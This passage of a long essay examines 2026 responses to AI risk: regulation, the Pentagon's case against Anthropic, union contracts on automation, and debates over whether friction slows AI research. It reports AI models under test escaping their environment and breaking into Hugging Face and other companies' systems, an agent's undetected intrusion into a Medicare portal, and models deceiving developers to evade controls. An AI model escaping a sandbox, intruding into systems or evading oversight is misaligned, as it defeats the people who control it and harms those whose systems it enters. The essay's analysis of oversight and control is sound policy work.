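The plan also depends on the goodwill of the companies it would regulate. The review recommends exchanging staff with the leading AI developers and encouraging them to open research and safety operations in Australia, because developers know the most about what their models can do. But a government that is trying to attract these companies may find it harder to fine them.

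### Have the incidents acted as an alarm?

Australia's case was one of several. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI reported that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. Three days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, an Australian professor said it was frightening to think what a malicious actor could do with the same systems. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

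The developers changed some of their practices. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI said it now monitors every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its most capable models. These precautions are useful, but the companies chose them and can drop them unless a law or regulator requires them.

| Case | Harm | Public disclosure | First official action | New binding rule |
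|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexualised images | Around January 1, 2026 | Almost immediate | January 26, 2026 (EU investigation) | December 2, 2026 (EU ban) |
| Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 (lawsuit) | December 2024 (Texas investigation) | January 2026 (California law) |
| Hugging Face | By July 2026 | July 21, 2026 | July 24, 2026 (Australian notice) | None in Australia |
| Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | September 24, 2026 | September 24, 2026 (taskforce) | None yet (planned for 2027) |

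These reactions are further evidence against part of Yudkowsky's "no fire alarm" claim. Ministers demanded action within hours of the Medicare disclosure, even though they described the breach as minor. The officials who reviewed it wrote that such incidents "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". In Hobbhahn's scenario, stories about incidents vanish within days, but the government was still announcing measures seven weeks after the Medicare disclosure.

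The incidents, however, persuaded officials to manage AI development more carefully, not to halt it. Australia proposed reporting rules, penalties and better cyber defences, and its plan would not require OpenAI to stop building more capable agents. If careful management is enough, the incidents worked as a fire alarm. Yudkowsky thinks it is nowhere near enough, so on his view officials noticed the alarm but their response was far too weak.

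### Rules that governments postponed or withdrew

The regulation that banned nudification apps also delayed a large part of the AI Act. The postponed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers, police, schools and border guards use to make decisions about people. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, these duties will start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, they will start on August 2, 2028. Arba Kokalari, one of the two lead negotiators, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

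ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) notes that the new timetable appeared nine days before the first of these duties would have applied. According to the regulation, the delay was needed because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check them. Scenarios mostly leave out how this kind of friction would slow AI down, but here it slowed the regulators.

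EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, thinks the changes did more than cause a delay. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) says companies will have to publish less information about systems they have decided are not high-risk. The original proposal would have removed the duty to register these systems altogether, and EDRi considers keeping that duty a success.

The delay probably has little effect on the chance of an AI takeover, because the high-risk duties mainly cover everyday uses of AI. The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice for those rules lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. Those rules were not delayed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that officials began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026. After four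 months, it is too early to know whether officials will ever make a developer change or withhold a model.

The United States withdrew its main federal measure on AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued.

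The two cases illustrate a trade-off between speed and durability. A president can issue an executive order without waiting for Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. The EU needed more than three years to pass the AI Act. Changing it took eight months and required the agreement of Parliament and the national governments, and most of the act stayed in place. A scenario in which a president averts disaster by executive order should also cover what happens to the order after the next election.

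### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used its powers against a developer that was trying to limit how its AI could be used. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War) prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require contractors to allow "any lawful use" of their AI.

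Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, an official ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

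Two courts then reached different results:

- **The federal court in northern California** ruled on a parallel designation under a different law. In August it found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.
- **The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.,** ruled on the designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk.

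The rulings can coexist because they concern different laws, but they conflict on how far judges should defer to the executive. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also says Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

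Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic's loss may therefore be temporary.

Even so, the timing favours the government. Hegseth issued the formal designation five days after Anthropic's refusal. The appeals court ruled 206 days after the designation, when the 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed. A company that wins such a case may already have lost the business. Other developers can see this, and Anthropic's lawyers argue that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

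The case undermines any scenario in which developers' own restrictions provide much of the safety. Many people would say that an elected government, rather than a private company, should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and this serious argument would apply even if Anthropic's limits were wise. The case also gives some support to the prediction in the *AI 2027* footnote that courts will be slow and will defer to the president, though the dissent and the California ruling show that judges don't always defer.

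### Barnett's forecast so far

In November 2023, Barnett forecast a 60–90% chance that the US would have sensible rules for uncovering AI deception before 2035. His examples included testing a model in a realistic simulation, having a separate "lie detector" model judge its answers, and examining its internal workings for hidden motives.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed anything of this kind. The closest American law was probably California's, adopted in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and to tell the state if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law covers deception a company has already found, but lets the company decide how hard to look, so it doesn't satisfy Barnett's condition.

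About 28% of the forecast period has passed. If such a rule were equally likely to arrive in any year, a 60% chance by 2035 would imply a 22% chance of having it by now, and a 90% chance would imply 47%. It is therefore not very surprising that no rule exists yet. On the same assumption, the chance of getting one in the remaining eight years is roughly 48–81%, down from 60–90% for the full period.

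That adjustment could be too harsh, because Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI became more capable, so the later years matter more than the early inaction. But it could also be too lenient, because AI has become far more capable since 2023 and federal rules became weaker over part of that period. His broader prediction that governments would pay attention has been more accurate than his prediction about what they would require.

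The new Congress improves the odds somewhat. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Internal documents can reveal delays like the ones in the Medicare case, so these powers could matter more than they do in *AI 2027*, where the subpoenas achieve nothing. Passing a new law will be harder, because until January 2029 it will need President Trump's signature or two thirds of both houses to override his veto.

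On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could ease each country's fear of slowing down alone. But the group works by consensus, and its declarations don't bind its members. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so if the talks drag on, Britain could spend 2027 without either.

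### Which harms does law reach quickly?

Governments moved fastest on nudification. The victims were easy to identify, the public could see the harm without the company's help, and hardly anyone would defend the product. The Character.AI cases also had identifiable victims, but most people heard about the first death only because of a lawsuit, so the official response started later.

Loss of control has few of these advantages. The Medicare portal's operators did not notice the intrusion for 83 days, and learned of it only because OpenAI searched its own records and chose to tell them. A ban on selling dangerous products would not have covered the agent, because it was internal. A rule strict enough to prevent such incidents would also restrict the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies, whereas X could block sexualised images and keep the rest of Grok.

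The pace of AI makes any delay more harmful. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and society's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They warn that neither side has an agreed measure and that a widening gap is not necessarily dangerous, but the concept is still useful for thinking about response times.

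As an invented example, suppose that AI ability, on some scale, doubles every six months. A rule that takes 11 months to arrive, like the nudification ban, would then apply to systems about 3.6 times as capable as those that prompted it. The EU's duties for high-risk systems will start 40 months after the AI Act entered into force, when systems would be about 100 times as capable. Many rules would still work, because a ban on nudification works equally well against a better image generator. A required test for deception might not, since a more capable model could learn to pass it.

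Governments can act in days when somebody already has the legal power. Hegseth designated Anthropic within a week, and the European Commission investigated X within a month, both under laws that had existed for years. For loss of control, most governments have no comparable power to order a developer to suspend a model it is using internally, and only a few places require developers to report what their models do in testing. Until that changes, governments will be able to use the law quickly only against early, minor cases of loss of control, and only after a developer chooses to report them.

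## What have workers and changing norms done?

Workers can act without waiting for a legislature. A union contract binds an employer as soon as both sides approve it, and employees can sometimes change a company's plans by threatening to leave. Between 2023 and 2026, unions won enforceable limits on AI and automation in a few industries. Those limits mostly affect how employers use the technology and whom they pay, and do little to slow its development.

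### Hollywood's writers

In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 99% of voting members approved the resulting contract, which ran until May 1, 2026.

Its AI rules mainly protect writers' pay and credit. According to WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the eastern branch of the writers' union, AI can't count as a writer. A studio therefore can't generate a script with AI, hand it to a writer and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and can't require writers to use AI.

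The contract did not settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI. The union only reserved the right to argue that this was already prohibited. In December 2024, it wrote to the heads of seven studios asking them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work.

The union reached its next contract easily. Fortune (2026) describes a surprise deal after a few weeks of talks, and WGAE's *Press Room* (2026) reports a vote of 4,282 to 456. The contract runs until May 1, 2030. The WGA summary lists one addition to the 2023 AI rules: a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the union, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment. The union can't block the licence, and the rule doesn't seem to cover an AI company that copies scripts without a licence.

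The writers' priority in 2026 was their health fund, which was short of money partly because fewer of them had work. They won at least $321 million for it. The union blames the job losses on a shrinking industry, so the losses aren't evidence that studios have evaded the AI rules. But a studio could obey those rules and still hire fewer writers, except where separate staffing minimums apply.

### The dockworkers' contract

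Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won stronger terms after a three-day strike in October 2024. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, signed a contract in March 2025 that runs until September 30, 2030. It covers 24,000 people at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

The full text is in USMX's *Master Contract*, published by the employers' group. Employers may not build fully automated terminals or operate ship-to-shore cranes remotely. Before they introduce other new technology, they must go through several steps:

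1. The employer notifies the union, and the two sides have 120 days to agree on staffing and protections at that port.
2. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter.
3. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to arbitration within 30 days.
4. The arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing, and the decision is binding.

The union can therefore delay a new machine for about seven months, plus the length of the hearing, but can't veto it. Its executive vice-president, Dennis Daggett, gave members a more favorable account of the terms. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* reports that he said new technology would need mutual consent and wouldn't reduce staffing or hours.

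An employer that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year. That would cover a year's basic pay for about 34 dockworkers at the current top rate of $54 an hour. A terminal operator that could eliminate many more jobs than that might prefer to pay, but the union may also stop work if the employer refuses to admit the violation.

The main gap is partial automation. "Fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal where people still control part of the process is allowed. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes semi-automated cranes that move containers part of the way on their own, so one worker can handle several cranes by video. Each new crane of this kind needs at least one operator while it serves ships and trucks at the same time, but cranes already in use keep their existing staffing.

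At the time of the deal, the Port of Virginia had 116 semi-automated cranes and planned to add 36. On those figures, about three quarters of its cranes would fall outside the new staffing rule. Fortune (2025) also notes that the contract gives ports more freedom to modernise than before.

Dockworkers have accepted new machinery in return for money. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid them a "container royalty" for each ton of cargo, to compensate for the jobs that containers eliminated. A similar deal would give workers a share of the gains from AI without slowing the use of AI.

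### Hyundai and the newsrooms

The largest recent strike over AI and robots achieved less. Hyundai's South Korean union, with roughly 40,000 members, wanted protection from Atlas, a humanoid robot. By June it was preparing to strike for this (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). Partial stoppages began in July, and the first full-day strike in ten years followed on August 21.

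The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) gives estimates of 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales (about $1.7 billion) lost to the strikes. Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) puts the loss at just over 1 trillion won.

Workers got a pay rise, and Hyundai agreed to hire 500 technical workers by 2028. On AI, the company promised only to share information about new technology and discuss its effects on employment, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). Hyundai plans to deploy the robots first in the US state of Georgia, from 2028, where the Korean union has no members. It is hard to call these terms a victory over automation, and World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) attacks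 the deal from the left.

Journalists are also bargaining over AI. Reuters staff voted overwhelmingly to authorise a strike in November 2026, then reached a tentative contract with a 12% pay rise and "AI guardrails" (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*). The *Seattle Times* has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories. Its union picketed in September because copy editors and photographers had no such protection (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*).

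The wording of these promises matters. Phillips, in *WHAT WE'RE READING*, relays a report that the newspaper company McClatchy fed a journalist's feature into an AI tool and published the rewritten version without his byline. An employer might argue that a ban on AI "writing stories" doesn't cover this, because a person wrote the original.

| Workers | Number | Main protection | Until | What employers can still do |
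|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers | About 11,500 | AI can't reduce a writer's pay or credit | May 2030 | Hire fewer writers; license scripts for AI training after giving notice |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | 24,000 | No fully automated terminals; talks or arbitration before new technology | September 2030 | Add semi-automated cranes |
| Hyundai workers in South Korea | About 40,000 | Information, talks and 500 new hires | Hiring runs to 2028 | Deploy humanoid robots, starting abroad |

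The two American contracts cover roughly one in 4,000 of the country's private-sector employees. Most workers could not easily get similar ones. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to unions, and that the workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members.

### Why AI weakens a strike

A strike works by costing the employer more than a settlement would. The cost depends on how hard the strikers are to replace, so AI that can do their work weakens the strike even if the employer never dismisses anyone.

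Suppose a strike costs a company $1 million a day and refusing a clause on AI would save it $20 million. The workers must be able to hold out for more than 20 days to make refusing cost the company more than it saves. If AI can keep 60% of the business running, the strike costs only $400,000 a day, and they must hold out for more than 50 days. Better AI also makes the clause more expensive to accept. If refusing it would then save $40 million, they must hold out for more than 100 days, but the workers' savings last no longer than before.

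As *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, workers have more reason to strike as their power to do so shrinks. According to Labor Notes, port employers wanted automated equipment partly to weaken strikes.

A long contract can help workers keep terms they won when they were harder to replace. The writers' and dockworkers' contracts run until 2030. In return, the dockworkers have mostly given up the right to strike until then, so they can't easily demand more if AI improves faster than they expected. Both unions will have to defend their protections when the contracts end, whatever AI can do by then.

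### Workers with a chokepoint

Some workers keep their power because an employer can't bypass them. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating a new contract. These watchmen, about 2% of the ports' workers, control the terminal gates. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reports that the employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the cargo. *Security Workers Reach Deal, Averting Strike at LA, Long Beach Ports* (2026) describes the tentative agreement that followed.

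A physical chokepoint lasts only until somebody automates it, and gates are probably easier to automate than cranes. Legal chokepoints can last longer, because they still apply when AI outperforms the workers they protect. Illinois passed laws in 2025 that prohibit using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Brookings lists similar bills in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and other states, covering workers such as journalists, teachers and truck drivers.

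Copyright gives writers a weaker version of this protection. American law protects only work with a human author, so a studio that generated a whole script with AI might be unable to stop others from copying it. But the studio can probably solve the problem by having a person rewrite enough of the script.

Governments can also refuse to create a chokepoint. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", a bill sponsored by the state's labour federation that would have required human review when employers relied mainly on software to discipline or fire someone. Unions that are too weak to win such a rule from employers may also be too weak to get it into law.

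### Have norms changed?

On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, tried to limit the use of AI by restricting each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October.

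That is an increase of 4.4% in a month. Doubling in two years takes growth of about 3% a month, so the limit produced no visible slowdown, although October is usually a busy month. The limit may still have stopped a few people from posting dozens of papers each. But most scientists never post more than two a month, and co-authors can take turns as the submitter, so a group of five could post ten. The monthly total also doesn't measure whether the papers got better, which was part of the limit's purpose.

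Students have responded more clearly. The number of undergraduates in computing programmes at American colleges fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, while overall undergraduate enrollment rose slightly. Over two years, computing enrollment fell by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students. The undergraduate decline is speeding up, since it was only about 7% in the first year.

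Press coverage links the fall in computing enrollment to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. Visa restrictions could also matter for graduate enrollment, because many graduate students come from abroad. A student who switches from computing to nursing is adapting to AI and may not want to slow it down. Lower enrollment would take years to affect AI developers, which hire only a small share of graduates. Smaller classes could also leave fewer people to test AI systems or work for regulators.

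In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) measured disapproval of AI use more directly, through four experiments with more than 4,400 people in total. Participants who imagined using AI at work expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell their managers about it. Other participants, who read descriptions of employees, did judge those who got help from AI more harshly than those who got other help or none.

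In a hiring exercise, people who rarely used AI themselves preferred candidates who didn't use it, but frequent users preferred candidates who did. The penalty for using AI also shrank when it was clearly useful for the job. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar et al., 2025) reports a similar penalty among 1,026 engineers who reviewed identical code. They rated the programmer's competence 9% lower if they believed the programmer had used AI. The penalty was 13% for women and 6% for men.

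This disapproval probably discourages some AI use, but it also encourages people to hide their use. A colleague who secretly uses AI avoids the penalty and still works faster. If frequent users don't disapprove, the norm should weaken as more people start using AI. For these reasons, the failure of the norm against relying on Agent-5 in *AI 2027* seems plausible.

### Who could slow AI development?

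All these responses concern how people use AI. Slowing its development would require action by workers whom developers can't easily replace, such as the electricians who build data centres, the people who make and ship computer chips, and AI researchers.

The first two groups have little reason to try to slow AI. Brookings describes an acute shortage of construction and engineering workers for the data centre boom, which gives those workers plenty of jobs and good bargaining power. The cargo passing through Los Angeles and Long Beach in the autumn of 2026 included equipment for AI data centres, so a strike by 250 watchmen could have delayed some of it, but there is no sign that the watchmen wanted to slow AI.

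Researchers have the power to influence how their employers use AI, and some have the motive. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

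The most powerful staff revolt protected a company's leader. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The revolt is a close precedent for the staff protests that protect OpenBrain's chief executive in *AI 2027*. But many employees would have lost money if OpenAI had collapsed, so the episode doesn't show that they would act together against their own financial interests.

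Some workers have acted individually. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it wouldn't take back their shares. California's AI safety law of September 2025 now protects staff at large developers who report catastrophic risks. These changes make a leak like the one in *AI 2027* a little easier, but they don't require anyone to act on the leaked information.

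The July 2026 petition on pacing AI went further, because employees of rival companies acted together. It helped make it respectable for companies to discuss a slowdown. By early December, no government had limited AI development in response, and the signatories hadn't threatened to stop work.

Workers and changing norms have restrained AI's use in a few workplaces but have barely affected its development. Researchers could affect development more if enough of them refused to work on a particular model. They would need to refuse while the company still depended on them, because a strike would be weaker once AI could do their research.

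## Do ordinary frictions slow the part of AI development that scenarios fear?

If ordinary friction, such as testing, permits and retraining, delays AI by decades, governments and the public will have far more time to respond than most scenarios give them. Friction clearly slows the use of AI in the wider economy, but it slows research inside AI companies much less, and takeover scenarios place the most dangerous step there.

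### Invention, innovation and adoption

The best-known case for friction is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It distinguishes between invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (people and organisations putting the products to use). Each has its own speed limit. A better model can appear suddenly, but a company may need years to build a dependable product from it, and an industry may need decades to reorganise its work around that product.

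Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station opened, electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners who simply switched to electricity gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, a change that also required different training and gave workers more autonomy.

Safety testing slows adoption further. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals that have had this experience have good reason to adopt the next product more slowly.

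Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of invention matters much less than people think, because AI's benefits and harms come mostly from deployment. They say this holds even if AI research speeds up without limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A clinical trial, for example, takes just as long no matter how capable the model that designed the drug is.

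### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied a few months later that the essay looks at the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users, not cautious hospitals, determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital needs a committee, a budget and a training course to introduce a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT alone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

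The essay reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. This small share is compatible with the 76%, since a doctor who asks one question a month counts fully towards the 76% and adds almost nothing to the hours. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of influence, because an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. That is a fair point about single decisions, but productivity depends more on how people spend the working day, so hours are a better measure of it.

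The two sides also disagree about why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety limited how fast the cars could gain experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how inefficiently AI learns, which could improve. Faster learning would remove only part of the delay, however. Society lets teenagers drive after a short test because it has a century of experience with human drivers, but a car that learned in 20 hours would still have to be proven safe.

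The most important part of the AI Futures Project's reply is that the scenario depends on AI companies, the government and the military adopting AI. AI companies face little regulation, employ people who are very good at using AI, and start using their newest models at once. The group concedes that factories face more barriers, but it expects a superintelligence to help overcome them, partly by influencing officials to cut red tape.

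The original essay is weakest on these adopters. Its evidence comes from hospitals, courts and offices, and it leaves out military AI on the grounds that classified systems need a separate analysis.

In November 2025, members of both groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expected that whenever AI automated one part of AI research, another part would become the bottleneck, so research would speed up, but not dramatically. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, it would not be normal at all.

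Narayanan and Kapoor still disagreed with *AI 2027* about whether a laboratory could produce strong AGI. They think it would need a long period of feedback from the real world, while *AI 2027* holds that automating AI research could be enough. The disagreement depended on whether AI research has bottlenecks of its own, rather than on how fast hospitals buy software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this to some extent. A footnote quotes their admission that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

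### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose that AI can't speed up a share *s* of some process at all, and that everything else runs *k* times faster. Work that used to take one year now takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* years, so the total speed rises by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

In computer science, Amdahl's law describes how the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. If a tenth of a year's work can't go faster and the rest goes 50 times faster, the work takes 0.1 + 0.018 = 0.118 years, which is about 8.5 times faster overall.

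| Share that can't speed up | Rest runs 5 times faster | Rest runs 50 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |

AI that is ten times better (50 instead of 5) barely helps when half of the work is stuck, but it helps a lot when only 1% is. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about the size of *s*, and especially about whether it stays the same.

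There are good reasons to think this limit won't hold. In the 8.5-fold case, the slow tenth takes 85% of the remaining time, so anyone who wants to go faster will focus on shrinking or skipping it. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another in fixed proportions. A laboratory that can't run experiments any faster might use its extra thinking time to choose better ones, and so need fewer.

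### Adoption in the wider economy

A large *s* is easiest to see in medicine. In an invented example, a new drug takes ten years, with four for discovery and six for clinical trials. If AI makes discovery 50 times faster, the drug takes 6.08 years, which is only 1.6 times faster overall. If regulators then find a safe way to halve the trials, it takes 3.08 years, or 3.2 times faster than the original ten. Faster discovery alone could not achieve this, because the trials would still take six years.

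Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use drug trials in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to explain a position they set out in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation called STABL. They criticise the expectation that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, which they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. But they are equally critical of people who identify a bottleneck and look no further. They ask whether testing can become faster, for instance through computer simulation, and they count the resistance to self-driving cars as an example of caution that holds back a safer technology.

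The leading advocates of the friction view therefore want to remove some of the friction, though they still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Scenario writers can't treat today's delays as permanent if even these researchers are trying to shorten them.

Spending on AI has grown very fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He asks whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year as it became a larger share of the total. According to its securities filing, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. But its quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% in the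 second quarter to 47% in the third, which would be 4.7-fold over a year if it continued.

Those sales are still small compared with the economy. Anthropic's worldwide revenue of $17 billion a quarter equals about 0.2% of American GDP. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

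The evidence from 2026 resembles the early years of electricity, when heavy investment had raised productivity little because owners had not yet rebuilt their factories. It could also be the early part of an exponential curve. At a growth rate of 4.7-fold a year, 0.2% would become about 1% after one year and nearly 5% after two. Two more years of data should show which description fits better.

### Research inside a developer

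An AI developer has no clinical trials or hospital committees, so its *s* should be much smaller. AI has changed coding more than any other part of the developer's work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic's research has sped up far less than the roughly 45-fold increase that would follow if every advance needed a fixed amount of code. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models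 on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

The formula can explain how so much code produced so little extra speed. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is now 45 times faster. Total speed then rises by a factor of just under 2, because the other half of the job takes as long as before. The one-half figure is a guess, so the close match with METR's estimate is luck. Much of the extra code must also be worth less than the old code, because when code takes almost no effort, people write tools and tests they would never have written by hand.

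METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a second measure. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, internal messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how people did each type of task, and a separate Claude model graded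 how much of it AI did. No type of work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of them.

A company's own model might overrate its contribution. That is less likely to explain the jump in six months, provided that Anthropic graded February's work in the same way. But even if the tasks in that 26% now took no time and everything else went at the old speed, research would be only 1.35 times faster (1/0.74). For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from work in which people still play a large part.

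### What AI still can't do in research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) suggests what the slow part might be. It comes from CRUX, a project in which Kapoor and his colleagues test AI on long, messy tasks. The researchers took two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors then graded the results.

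The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and an author who has spent months on a question may judge another attempt harshly. Still, the result fits Anthropic's figures well. AI has made the engineering fast, but deciding what to try and interpreting the results remain slow.

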